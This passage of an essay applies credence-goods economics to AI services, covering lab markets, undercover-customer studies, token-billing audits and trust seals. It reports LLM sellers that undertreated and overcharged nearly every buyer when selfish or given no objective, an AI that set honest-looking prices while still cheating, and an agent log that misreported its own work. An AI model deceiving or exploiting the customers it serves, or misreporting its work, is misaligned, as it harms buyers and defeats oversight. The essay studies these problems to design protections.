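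The experiment's software enforced liability by making undertreatment impossible. The results therefore show the value of a guaranteed solution, not of any legal rule. Real guarantees are harder to enforce, because a bad repair may take months to fail and a car may break down for reasons unrelated to the repair. Owners who know they will be fully compensated also have less reason to look after the car.

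### Why equal mark-ups did not emerge

In theory, verifiability works by making sellers choose equal mark-ups across treatments. In the version with verifiability alone, only about 4% of posted prices had equal mark-ups. About 95% had a larger mark-up on the cheap treatment, which rewards sellers for undertreating.

The most common prices were 6 and 8, which may have appealed to sellers because they look fair. If the seller is honest, buyer and seller each gain 3 on average. But sellers earn 4 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one, so they earn more by dishonestly giving the cheap one to a buyer with a big problem, who then loses 6.

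Without competition, the theory predicts prices of 6 and 10, which would give the seller 4 from every deal and the buyer an average of only 2. A buyer with a big problem would pay 10 for a repair worth 10. Sellers may have thought this too greedy, or expected buyers to refuse.

Even when mark-ups were equal, sellers overtreated about 40% of the buyers with small problems. This figure rests on few cases, but the researchers have a plausible explanation. At prices of 4 and 8, the most common equal mark-ups, the seller earns 2 from either treatment. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore overtreat to make their earnings equal, without losing any money.

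Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck tested this explanation in *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* by setting the prices themselves and observing which treatments sellers chose. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers behaved as the theory assumes, putting their own earnings first and helping the buyer when it cost them nothing. Most of the others seemed to care about equality or about the total gain, and a few were spiteful.

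When mark-ups are equal, a seller earns the same whether they help or harm the buyer, so the buyer is protected only if sellers are kind. Liability doesn't depend on kindness, because a seller who overtreats pays for the extra work and one who undertreats breaks the rules.

The explanation may not carry over to AI companies, which are unlikely to overtreat a customer out of envy. A company that cares only about profit is closer to the seller in the theory than the students were, so equal mark-ups might work better for AI. But customers would lose the benefit of sellers who are honest even when it lowers their profit.

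### Reputation, competition and misplaced trust

Buyers in the theory work out what each seller will do and pay accordingly, even in the market without protection. They never trust a seller too much, so a feature could not raise their trust without improving reliability.

The students were easier to fool. In the versions without liability, competition or reputation, buyers earned about 1 on average, although they could have had 1.6 by staying out. Some did stay out and are included in that average. Judging from the published averages, those who traded earned only about 0.3 with no protection and 0.5 with verifiability.

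Buyers learned slowly. Without liability, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful treatment, and 32% did so after an undertreatment. Half of all buyers had a small problem in any given round, so even a seller who always provided the cheap treatment satisfied that half. Buyers can learn little about such a seller from a few good outcomes, just as users can learn little about an AI system with rare failures from a short clean record.

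When buyers had no other protection, being able to recognise sellers raised the share who traded from 45% to 63%, but it did not reduce undertreatment, which was 53% without reputation and 56% with it. With reputation, sellers overcharged less often but earned more, and buyers earned no more. Being able to recognise sellers had much the same effect as the transparency features that raise trust without helping users tell reliable AI output from unreliable output.

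The results were more hopeful in markets with verifiability, where undertreatment was 60% without reputation and 38% with it. This difference could be chance, but undertreatment was reliably lower, at 36%, when sellers had both a reputation and competitors. Perhaps sellers are more careful when buyers can both see the treatment and remember who provided it. Buyers could remember only their own experience, so public reviews might work better, though only for failures that customers notice.

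Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought most buyers into the market. It did not reliably reduce any of the three kinds of mistreatment. The versions with competition but no reputation come closest to the worked market, and buyers' average earnings can be compared with the predictions.

| Protection | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.21 |
| Verifiability | 5 | 2.18 |
| Liability | 5 | 4.56 |

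Verifiability looks somewhat more useful with competition than without it, but buyers still got less than half of what the theory predicted. Liability came close to the prediction, but sellers did less well, cutting their prices so far that they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

### An agent's log as verifiability

An AI service can mistreat its customers in the same three ways. It can use its largest model for a task a small one could do, use a small model for a task too hard for it, or bill for work it never did. A log that shows which model ran, for how long and with which tools is like the replaced part in the boot. The shop owner with the broken checkout page could use it to check her bill.

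But she couldn't tell from the log whether the agent needed to rewrite forty files or whether the repair would last. A log can prevent overcharging, while overtreatment and undertreatment depend on what the seller gains from them.

Even preventing overcharging requires a log that the seller cannot fake. An agent's own log can be false, like the one that counted an extra item in the pizza order. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that users cannot directly see whether the agent used a tool at all. A log that the agent writes is therefore more like a mechanic's invoice than like the old part. A log that separate software records automatically is closer to being verifiable.

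The customer also has to understand the log. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a replaced part proves little to someone who can't tell an oil filter from an air filter, or who doesn't know whether the part came from their own car. Most customers of a coding agent would have the same trouble with a list of commands.

Finally, customers would need to know the seller's mark-ups, and AI companies rarely publish what it costs them to run each model. How a company charges gives some indication. If it charges by use and earns more from its largest model, it has a reason to overtreat. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it is paid the same whatever it provides, so it has no reason to overtreat or overcharge but has a reason to provide the cheapest service that customers will accept.

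A flat fee is the uniform price from the liability case, but without liability it rewards undertreatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that this may explain complaints about American health plans that charge each member a fixed amount. Patients said these plans gave them cheap treatments when they needed expensive ones, and some of the plans had obtained relief from liability. But the cheaper treatments may have been enough, which patients can seldom judge.

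The experiment suggests that logs on their own will do little to make AI services better. If anything, it overstates how useful verifiability is, because the students always found out whether the treatment had worked. A shop owner whose new checkout page has a security hole may not find out for years. She couldn't tell what work she needed, and she can't tell whether it was done well either. Neither her own experience nor a guarantee protects her until someone discovers the hole.

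### Sellers who do not know

The sellers in the model diagnose every problem perfectly and for free, but an AI company may not know how reliable its own system is at a given task. For example, the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases didn't include one for flattery when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. A company can usually learn more by testing, but testing costs money and customers can't see how much the company has done.

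Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, study experts who must put in effort to find out what a customer needs, when the customer cannot observe that effort. They find that price competition conflicts with careful diagnosis. Contrary to the usual advice, limiting price competition makes the market as a whole better off.

The worked market has a related problem if each diagnosis costs the seller 0.5. With verifiability and prices of 3 and 7, a seller earns 0.5 by diagnosing and 1 by guessing. Changing the prices doesn't help, because the seller's income depends on which treatment it provides, not on whether that treatment was right. If buyers cannot punish bad guesses by going elsewhere, no seller will pay for a diagnosis. The best remaining offer is the expensive treatment for everyone at a price of 7, which gives buyers 3 instead of 5.

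Liability gives sellers a reason to diagnose. A liable seller who doesn't diagnose has to provide the expensive treatment every time, at a cost of 6. One who does diagnose spends 4 on treatment on average and 0.5 on the diagnosis, which saves 1.5. With these numbers, sellers will diagnose as long as it costs them less than 2.

When the diagnosis is unreliable rather than expensive, liability can lead to overtreatment. Dulleck and colleagues point out that sellers who fear being sued for doing too little will do too much, and suggest this as one reason overtreatment is more common in medicine than in their experiment. An AI company with the same fear might run its largest model on every request, or have its agents repeat checks that almost never find anything.

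Testing an AI system also differs from diagnosing a patient because one set of tests can serve millions of customers. The cost per customer may be tiny, which makes it harder to excuse a company for not testing. But a company gains few customers from results it keeps private, and it may lose some if it publishes bad ones.

### Errors without a motive

In the model, sellers fail to solve a problem only when they choose to, but most errors by AI systems are not choices by the seller. When a chatbot invents a court case, its maker saves no money and would probably prefer a correct answer. Equal mark-ups remove a seller's reason to cheat, but they don't make a system more capable. A company could publish every log, charge fair prices and still sell an agent that often fails.

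The economics of fraud therefore explains only some of the harm from AI errors. It applies most directly to choices a company controls, such as which model handles a request, how long it runs, how much testing is done before a release and what the interface shows about the result. A company that leaves out a confidence display because it would discourage customers is making such a choice, even if every error is an accident.

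Liability can reduce accidental errors as well as deliberate ones, but for accidental errors the company has to promise to pay when its system fails, because it cannot promise that the system will always work. Suppose a system fails in 4% of jobs and the company must pay the buyer 10 each time. This adds 0.4 to the average cost of a job, and competition would raise the price by about the same amount. Buyers are then no worse off on average, and the company saves 0.2 per job if it halves the failure rate. With verifiability alone, the company would be paid the same for failed jobs as for successful ones, so reducing failures would save it nothing.

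The payment works as an incentive only if buyers notice the failure, can show that the system caused it and can collect the money. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites older research which found that when the harm exceeds a seller's assets, those assets limit what the seller can pay, whatever a court awards. A small company whose agent can delete a large customer's records may therefore have much less reason to be careful than the possible damage would suggest.

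## Overtreatment, undertreatment and overcharging by human experts and AI services

Economists measure mistreatment in real markets by sending in customers whose needs they already know. Tests of dentists, taxi drivers, mechanics and computer repairers have all found it. Later experiments put AI systems in the seller's place.

### Undercover customers

In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent the same patient to 180 dentists in Switzerland. He was in his twenties and had a recent X-ray and one superficial cavity. According to The Journalist's Resource, Swiss guidelines advise brushing such a cavity and checking it again after a year rather than filling it. Fifty of the dentists (27.8%) recommended treatment.

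Some of the dentists who recommended treatment may have been mistaken or overcautious rather than dishonest. But dentists who could offer earlier appointments, and so presumably had more empty slots to fill, recommended treatment more often. The published version of *Health Services as Credence Goods* adds that on standard visits the patient received fewer treatment recommendations when he appeared to have a higher social status.

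Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review the main results for the other trades. In Athens, researchers took 348 taxi rides. About 45% of the drivers made at least a short detour, and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance driven.

The passengers posed as locals, Greeks from out of town, or foreigners. Drivers took the two groups who didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. Overcharging rose from 6% to 22% when the passenger spoke English and so seemed unlikely to know how Greek fares work. The drivers seem to have cheated mostly in ways the passenger could not check.

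Henry Schneider's undercover visits to garages showed that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) cites the same study for an undertreatment rate of around 75%. The two figures are compatible because a mechanic can overlook a real fault and replace a working part on the same visit. The figures also suggest that incompetence explains some of the bad service, since a garage earns nothing by overlooking a fault.

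In Austria, computer repair shops charged undercover customers about €70 on average. When customers mentioned that an insurer would pay, the average bill rose by more than 80%. The shops replaced more parts than necessary and billed for more hours than they had worked. Taxi drivers in Athens overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would cover the fare and 20% of the others.

Employers also pay for many AI services. A developer who uses a coding agent at work has little reason to ask whether a smaller model would have been enough, and the seller can guess this from the account type.

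### Better-informed buyers

Customers who seem knowledgeable tend to get better service. Life insurance agents in India recommended suitable products as little as 5% of the time, but they gave better advice to customers who appeared to understand insurance.

Buyers take a risk when they tell a seller their own diagnosis. In an experiment with German computer repair shops, customers who offered a correct diagnosis paid about the same as customers who offered none, while those who offered a wrong one paid twice as much. If a chatbot or other online tool is wrong 10% of the time, repeating its diagnosis to the shop would raise the average bill by about 10% and bring no benefit.

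Telling buyers about a seller's motives can also backfire. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite research suggesting that when advisers disclose a conflict of interest, their advice may become more biased and clients may become less likely to reject it. Clients learn from the disclosure that the adviser has a reason to mislead them, but not whether this particular advice is misleading.

In later work on computer repairs, cited in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, online ratings improved outcomes for customers, but self-diagnosis did not. Ratings pool the experience of many customers, whereas a single customer's promise to come back may achieve little. Schneider told some garages that he was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and others that he was about to move away. The first group charged about 37% less for diagnosis but did not do better repairs. They apparently competed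 on price, the part of the service he could judge.

Evidence on whether competition reduces cheating is mixed. In Germany, garages with more rivals within ten kilometres were less likely to cheat, but Swiss dentists with more rivals nearby recommended just as much unnecessary treatment. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found more cheating in a laboratory market when sellers competed on price than when prices were fixed. Low prices make a good reputation less profitable, and the buyers in that experiment were also more willing to return to a seller who had undertreated them.

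### Second opinions

The dentist experiment also tested whether the prospect of a second opinion makes the first seller more careful, and found no clear effect. The patient told some dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where other dentists gave free advice, and that he was waiting for a reply. Of these dentists, 27% recommended treatment, compared with 29% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

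A patient who actually gets a second opinion may still benefit. If each dentist independently has a 27.8% chance of recommending an unnecessary filling, two dentists will both recommend one for only about 8% of patients. But they will disagree about 40% of the time, and the patient then has to find a third dentist or guess.

In a later laboratory experiment by Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, buyers could consult a second seller. This reduced overtreatment, but the market as a whole gained only when a second visit was cheap. The result is encouraging for AI, because a second opinion from an AI service costs little.

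Agreement between two models is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is about 99% likely to be right. If they always fail on the same questions, they always agree, and their answer is still only 90% likely to be right.

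Sellers may also adapt to buyers who shop around. Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Less for More*, model a seller who deliberately recommends a repair that is too small. The buyer accepts because it is cheap. When it fails, she returns to the same seller because finding a new one takes more effort, and the seller then sells her the expensive repair as well.

In this model, buyers do better when sellers can see their earlier diagnoses. The model is theoretical, but its main condition probably holds for coding agents. Once an agent has worked on a company's software for months, asking it for another fix is easier than introducing a competitor's agent to the code.

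### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Darby and Karni suggested in 1973 that one expert could diagnose the problem and another fix it. An expert who earns nothing from the treatment has no financial reason to recommend too much of it. American doctors who were not radiologists ordered many more MRI scans when they bought their own machines and could bill for the scans.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which participants played doctors and patients. Separating diagnosis from treatment reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. The total gain was about 5%, which could be due to chance. Payment methods involve a similar trade-off. In experiments, doctors paid for each service tend to overtreat, while those paid a fixed amount per patient tend to undertreat.

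Helmut Bester and Matthias Dahm proposed a contract that would, in theory, avoid this trade-off. If the diagnosing expert recommends the cheap treatment and it fails, that expert earns less and the treating expert earns more. The patient pays the same total for the cheap treatment whether or not it works, so she has no reason to lie about the result. The diagnosing expert therefore loses money by recommending too little treatment, without gaining any by recommending too much.

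The contract works only if the patient can tell whether the treatment succeeded. Separating diagnosis from treatment also costs more where one expert could easily do both. A pharmacist can fill a prescription someone else wrote, but a second mechanic may have to take the engine apart again.

A customer of AI services could similarly use one company's model to judge how much work a task needs and another company's agent to do it. This would be cheap for a short question but could be expensive for a large software project, because both systems might have to read most of the code.

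### AI systems as sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei used the same market as Dulleck and colleagues' student experiment, but with AI systems in some of the roles. Each group traded only once, so sellers could not build a reputation. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and has since replaced several times.

When AI systems acted as both buyers and sellers, no buyer entered the market unless sellers were liable for solving the problem. The buyers expected sellers to cheat and were usually right, because AI sellers cheated both when told to maximise their own income and when given no objective.

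People were more trusting and more trustworthy. About two thirds of human buyers approached a human seller even without protection, and about 30% of human sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer. Verifiability again did not change how many buyers took part, while liability raised the share to almost 80%.

Erlei then let human buyers choose among AI sellers, which he had instructed to maximise the income of the people they worked for. One version of the AI had only the rules of the game. A second also had data from 300 simulated AI markets, and a third had the rules and data from 300 choices by human buyers. Without liability, all three versions gave every buyer the cheap treatment, and they charged the higher price whenever the rules allowed it. When buyers had no protection, only 44% to 50% of them approached an AI seller.

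The table compares human sellers with the range for the three AI versions. It shows sellers' share of the income rather than the amount they earned, because the maximum a group could earn apparently differed. The published averages imply a maximum of about 18 for a human group and about 24 for an AI group.

| Protection | Sellers | Income achieved, as a share of the maximum | Sellers' share of that income |
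|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human | 61% | 30% |
| None | AI | 37% to 38% | 59% to 109% |
| Verifiability | Human | 65% | 27% |
| Verifiability | AI | 39% to 43% | 44% to 52% |
| Liability | Human | 84% | 34% |
| Liability | AI | 83% to 84% | 31% to 62% |

A share above 100% means that buyers as a group lost money. Without protection, AI sellers made the market much less productive but took most or all of what it produced. A business might therefore gain by replacing honest staff with a selfish AI, even though its customers would lose more than it gained. Liability prevented the drop in total income, but two of the three AI versions still took about twice the share that human sellers did.

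Under verifiability, the AI version with data from human markets charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, for a profit of 2 on either. Human sellers often set equal mark-ups like these, and buyers have good reason to take them as a sign of honesty. Buyers approached this version about as often as they approached human sellers, and more often than they approached the other two AI versions.

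The AI still gave every buyer the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. It had learned to set the prices that honest sellers set, but it had not learned to act honestly. This also gives less reason to expect that equal mark-ups alone would keep a purely profit-seeking AI honest.

### Disclosing the AI's objective

In the last experiment, human sellers could set prices and choose treatments themselves or leave both to the AI, and most chose the AI. Each seller made this decision once with an AI that always maximised the seller's own income and once with an AI whose objective the seller could choose. When sellers could choose the objective, a small majority of those who used the AI picked one that also took the buyer's income into account. About 20% told it to be fair to both sides, and one of the two most popular choices was to maximise the combined income of buyer and seller.

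Buyers always saw the prices and whether a seller was using the AI, but only some saw the AI's objective. The table shows the results without liability or verifiability. Incomes are averages per person.

| AI's objective | Shown to buyers? | Income achieved, as a share of the maximum | Buyer's income | Seller's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the seller | Yes | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the seller | No | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
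| Always selfish | Yes | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always selfish | No | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When sellers could choose the AI's objective, showing it to buyers raised the share who entered the market from 66% to 80%. When the AI was always selfish, showing this reduced the share from 70% to 56%. Disclosure therefore shifted trust in the direction sellers deserved, as a good transparency feature should.

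The prices help explain why the AI's objective mattered so much. The selfish AI charged 3 for the cheap treatment and 5 for the expensive one, while the AI that maximised combined income charged 4 and 8. The selfish AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged 5, so its buyers gained 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 on average, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. The other AI, if it treated and billed honestly, charged 6 on average and always solved the problem, leaving buyers with 4. A buyer who saw only the prices would still prefer the selfish AI.

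At these prices, the selfish AI earned 3 per customer and the honest one earned 2, so honesty was more profitable only if it attracted enough extra customers. Buyers could not reward honesty while the AI's objective was hidden. Once buyers could see the objective, the share choosing a selfish AI fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing one that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%.

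This disclosure worked better than most of the links, logs and labels tested elsewhere because it revealed an instruction that controlled the seller's behaviour. The experiment's software gave the AI the same objective it showed the buyer, so a seller could not display a generous objective and use a selfish one. As Erlei points out, if nobody checked, every seller would claim to be generous and buyers would learn to ignore the claim.

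Sellers also have a reason to resist disclosing the AI's objective. When buyers had no other protection, sellers earned the most if the AI was selfish and buyers did not know it. When buyers could verify the treatment, sellers earned the most if they chose the AI's objective and buyers were shown it, so some might disclose it voluntarily. When sellers were liable, disclosure made no reliable difference to incomes.

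The sellers did not know that buyers might see their choice of objective, so the experiment does not show which objectives they would have chosen if they had known. A true instruction also does not guarantee good behaviour. In the AI-only markets with verifiability, sellers told to care only about fairness still undertreated half of the buyers who had a big problem.

Both instructions and training shape how commercial AI products behave. Publishing GPT-4o's instructions would probably not have revealed that a new training signal had made the model flatter users. A disclosure rule for real systems would therefore need to include tests of whether the model does what its stated objective implies.

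Showing buyers that a seller uses AI, without showing how well the seller uses it, can discourage sellers from using AI that would improve their work. Erlei and Meub let human experts rent an algorithm that raised the accuracy of their diagnoses to as much as 90%. Without it, skilled experts were right 75% of the time and unskilled ones 50%. Buyers could see which experts had rented it. When buyers could return to the same expert, skilled experts rented the algorithm less often than unskilled ones, apparently because they feared renting it would make them look unskilled. As a result, their customers got less accurate diagnoses than they could have.

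### A newer model in both roles

Erlei and Lukas Meub returned to AI-only markets in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some markets lasted 16 rounds, so buyers could learn from experience. Prices fell in the first few rounds, and almost all buyers then entered the market. But they responded mainly to low prices rather than to whether the mark-ups gave sellers a reason to cheat.

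The table shows how often sellers undertreated buyers with a big problem. The human figures come from the student experiment by Dulleck and colleagues. In both studies, sellers competed and buyers could not recognise them from one round to the next.

| Sellers | No protection | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 53% |
| AI with no stated objective | 100% | 100% |
| AI told to maximise its own income | 100% | 97% |
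| AI told to be fair | 2% | 0% |
| AI told to maximise combined income | 6% | 3% |

A one-sentence instruction thus had a larger effect than verifiability did. The experiment did not test disclosure, so it doesn't show whether AI buyers would have used information about a seller's objective.

AI buyers also tended to choose the cheapest seller. With no protection, an AI seller with any customers typically served about three of the four buyers, while a student seller with any customers served one or two. The fair and generous AI sellers sometimes set prices so low that they lost money.

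The effects on income are harder to interpret. With no protection, letting buyers recognise sellers raised total income when sellers had no stated objective and reduced it when they were selfish. With verifiability, it raised total income in both cases. But in some versions, total income was higher than is possible if half of the problems are big and sellers nearly always undertreat. Those versions probably had unusually many small problems, so part of the difference in income may be luck.

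GPT-5.1 is also no longer current, and newer models may behave differently. But two models from rival companies cheated when nobody told them what to aim for, so the cheating is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. A more serious problem is that the game may not resemble real work. The instructions called the participants "Player A" and "Player B" and told the AI to find a strategy. A model that exploits Player B in an abstract game might not recommend an unnecessary operation to a patient.

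### Billing by the token

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge per token and write the bill themselves, so they can overcharge even if the AI deceives no one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can consist of different numbers of tokens. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge the customer twice as much for the same word.

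An AI company that charges per token can bill for more tokens than its model generated, like a mechanic who bills for four hours after working two. The customer cannot see how the model produced the text, and each invented token adds its full price to the company's revenue but nothing to the cost of generating the answer. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that some overstatement could remain profitable even if companies had to reveal the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

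The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. Anyone can count the characters in an answer, and splitting a word into different tokens does not change how many characters it has.

They also prove that no other kind of price removes the company's incentive to misreport tokens, provided that the bill is the sum of the prices of the individual tokens. If a token cost less than the smaller pieces it could be split into, the company would gain by reporting the pieces. If it cost more, the company would gain by reporting the pieces as one token. A token must therefore cost exactly as much as its pieces. Since tokens can be split until only single characters remain, the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

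A company could switch without changing its average profit by setting

price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character.

If a company that charges $10 per million tokens switched to charging by the character, the equivalent price would be $2.50 per million characters, assuming its tokens average four characters. Its profit would vary more from answer to answer, because text with short tokens, which is common in languages other than English, takes more computation per character. In a test with a small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on the company's original profit margin.

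Charging by the character prevents only this form of overcharging. A company could still earn more by making its model wordier, which is closer to overtreatment. Customers also could not count the characters in hidden reasoning that the company bills for.

An outside auditor could check token counts instead. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) propose that the auditor send the company a series of questions. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts this from the reported number. The difference, *E*, updates a running score that starts at 1:

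new score = old score × (1 + *λE*),

where *λ* sets how strongly each answer counts. For an honest company, *E* averages zero, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 1 in 20. For a company that overstates its counts, *E* is positive on average and the score tends to rise. The auditor raises the alarm when it passes 20.

In tests, the method caught simulated cheating within about 70 answers. Smaller overstatements take longer to detect, but they do customers less harm. The auditor needs the model's probabilities, which anyone can obtain if the developer has published the full model. Otherwise, the company would have to grant access, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

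Both papers show that overcharging is possible and would be profitable, but they don't measure how often it happens. Their experiments used openly available models and simulated dishonest companies, and did not examine real bills. A large company that padded its bills would break its contracts and, if caught, could lose far more in business than it had gained. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that firms in other credence-goods markets have taken such risks, as when car makers falsified emissions data, and that many smaller AI providers have less of a reputation to lose.

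### Serving a cheaper model

A company could also sell access to a large model but answer some requests with a smaller one. The customer then overpays, and if the smaller model's answer is not good enough, she is also undertreated. This differs from a service that openly picks a model for each request, because its customers have not paid for a particular model.

Charging by the character doesn't prevent a provider from substituting a cheaper model, since that model's answers can be just as long. Customers can't easily detect the substitution from the text. Even a large model sometimes gives poor answers, so one bad answer is weak evidence of substitution, and a small model may answer every easy question well.

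Other researchers have developed tests that compare a service's answers with those expected from the advertised model, and contracts that pay according to the quality of the answers. Under such a contract, a company that secretly used a weaker model would earn less whenever its answers were worse. But someone has to grade the answers, and customers buying a credence good cannot reliably do that themselves.

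## Certification and trust seals

Customers who cannot judge an AI system's answers could rely on someone who can. Certification is a third party's statement that a product or seller meets a standard, and a trust seal is the badge used to show buyers that certification. People can see a seal at a glance, so it might help the many users who never open a link or read a log. It can also mislead them, because bad sellers often have more to gain from a seal than good ones.

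### Why bad sellers want seals

Like any other transparency feature, a seal should raise trust only if good sellers have it more often than bad ones. But sellers decide for themselves whether to apply. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while an unknown shop that plans to sell its customers' addresses may get hardly any business without one.

Suppose a seal is worth 10 to a good seller and 20 to a bad one, and applicants pay a fee whether or not they pass. The certifier passes every good applicant and catches a share *d* of the bad ones. Good sellers apply if the fee is below 10. Bad sellers apply if it is below 20 times their chance of passing. Only good sellers apply when

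(1 − *d*) × 20 < fee < 10.

No fee can satisfy this unless the certifier catches more than half of the bad applicants. With a fee of 8, it has to catch more than 60%.

Checks make the seal more expensive for bad sellers than for good ones, which is necessary for a signal to work in Spence's model. A good seller pays 8 once, while a bad seller who passes 40% of the time has to apply two and a half times on average. That costs the bad seller 20, which is as much as the seal is worth to it.

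If the certifier checks nothing, a fee below 10 attracts all sellers, and buyers learn nothing from the seal. A fee between 10 and 20 attracts only the bad sellers, so raising the price of an unchecked seal can make it a sign of bad quality. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of an offer to attract the people it was meant to keep out.

Some certifiers may charge only the applicants they approve. Bad sellers then lose nothing by applying, so the checks can screen some of them out but won't discourage them from trying. If all sellers apply and the certifier approves every good seller but rejects 60% of the bad ones, good sellers are two and a half times as likely as bad sellers to have the seal.

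### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

In the 2000s, many American websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that charged its members up to $7,999 a year. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' reports of their own practices and on complaints from users. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others.

Visitors could not see which sites were trustworthy, so Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software visited websites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived there. It also used an isolated computer to install the programs a site offered and check them for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million of the most popular sites. He also looked at BBBOnline's privacy seal. BBBOnline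 belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of American organisations that handle complaints about businesses.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By these counts, untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal. Seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's estimate of the odds that a site was trustworthy from about 39 to 1 to about 17 to 1. Most sites with the seal were still safe, so visitors who trusted them rarely came to harm. But the seal probably made visitors less cautious when it should have made them more cautious.

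Sites that offer downloads and sign-up forms can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than plain-text pages, and they may also have more use for a privacy seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only such sites. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant.

BBBOnline had stricter rules. Applicants had to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy requirements. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven if they had been no better than other sites. That difference could be due to chance, so the evidence that BBBOnline's seal was a good sign is much weaker than the evidence that TRUSTe's was a bad one.

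Strict checking also kept BBBOnline's privacy seal programme small. It had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 seals, and eventually closed to newcomers. The Better Business Bureau's general reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had some 50,000 members, which Edelman found somewhat less trustworthy than the members with a privacy seal.

TRUSTe's rules also covered less than visitors might have assumed. They did not forbid a site to offer software that came with spyware or limit how many emails it could send, so a site could follow every rule and still send its users hundreds of messages a week.

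### TRUSTe's reply

An earlier published version of Edelman's study named four certified sites that he considered especially bad. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman reports TRUSTe's response. TRUSTe pointed out that two no longer had the seal, said it had listed a third by mistake, and promised further tests of the fourth. It also argued that the results reflected peculiarities of SiteAdvisor's ratings.

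Edelman answered that the first two sites had kept their seals for at least eight and thirteen months, and that their practices had been bad throughout. The site listed by mistake had at least six near-identical sister sites on the same list. Even if the sample included all ten of these sites, removing them would still leave 4.4% of TRUSTe members untrustworthy, well above 2.5%.

TRUSTe's objection to SiteAdvisor is stronger, because SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still meet TRUSTe's standards. But a visitor deciding whether to type in an email address presumably cares about spam, whatever the seal certifies.

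The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, later accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). At the fees Edelman recorded, 25 of its highest-paying members would have paid that much in a year.

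### Why a bad seal can survive

If visitors knew that a seal was worthless, they would ignore it, and websites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some visitors learned slowly or not at all. A certifier can start with respectable members, build a good name, and then sell the use of that name to less respectable ones.

TRUSTe's membership lists fit this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, not only popular sites. However, Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and assumed that sites had not changed. Some untrustworthy early members may have disappeared before anyone rated them, which would make the early lists look more trustworthy than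 they were.

A website can run an A/B test to see whether displaying the seal increases registrations, and one TRUSTe customer reported an increase. Visitors have no comparable way to find out whether sites with the seal treat people better.

### When the seller pays the certifier

TRUSTe earned a fee for each site it certified but not for sites it refused. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe also told visitors in its terms of use not to rely on its certifications, so it faced little risk if they did.

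A strict decision costs the certifier a fee immediately, while a lenient one damages its reputation later, if buyers notice at all. Certifiers therefore have a reason to be lenient, even though a seal that nobody believes is worth nothing to sellers. The temptation is greater when sellers can choose between certifiers, because a strict one may lose its clients to a rival.

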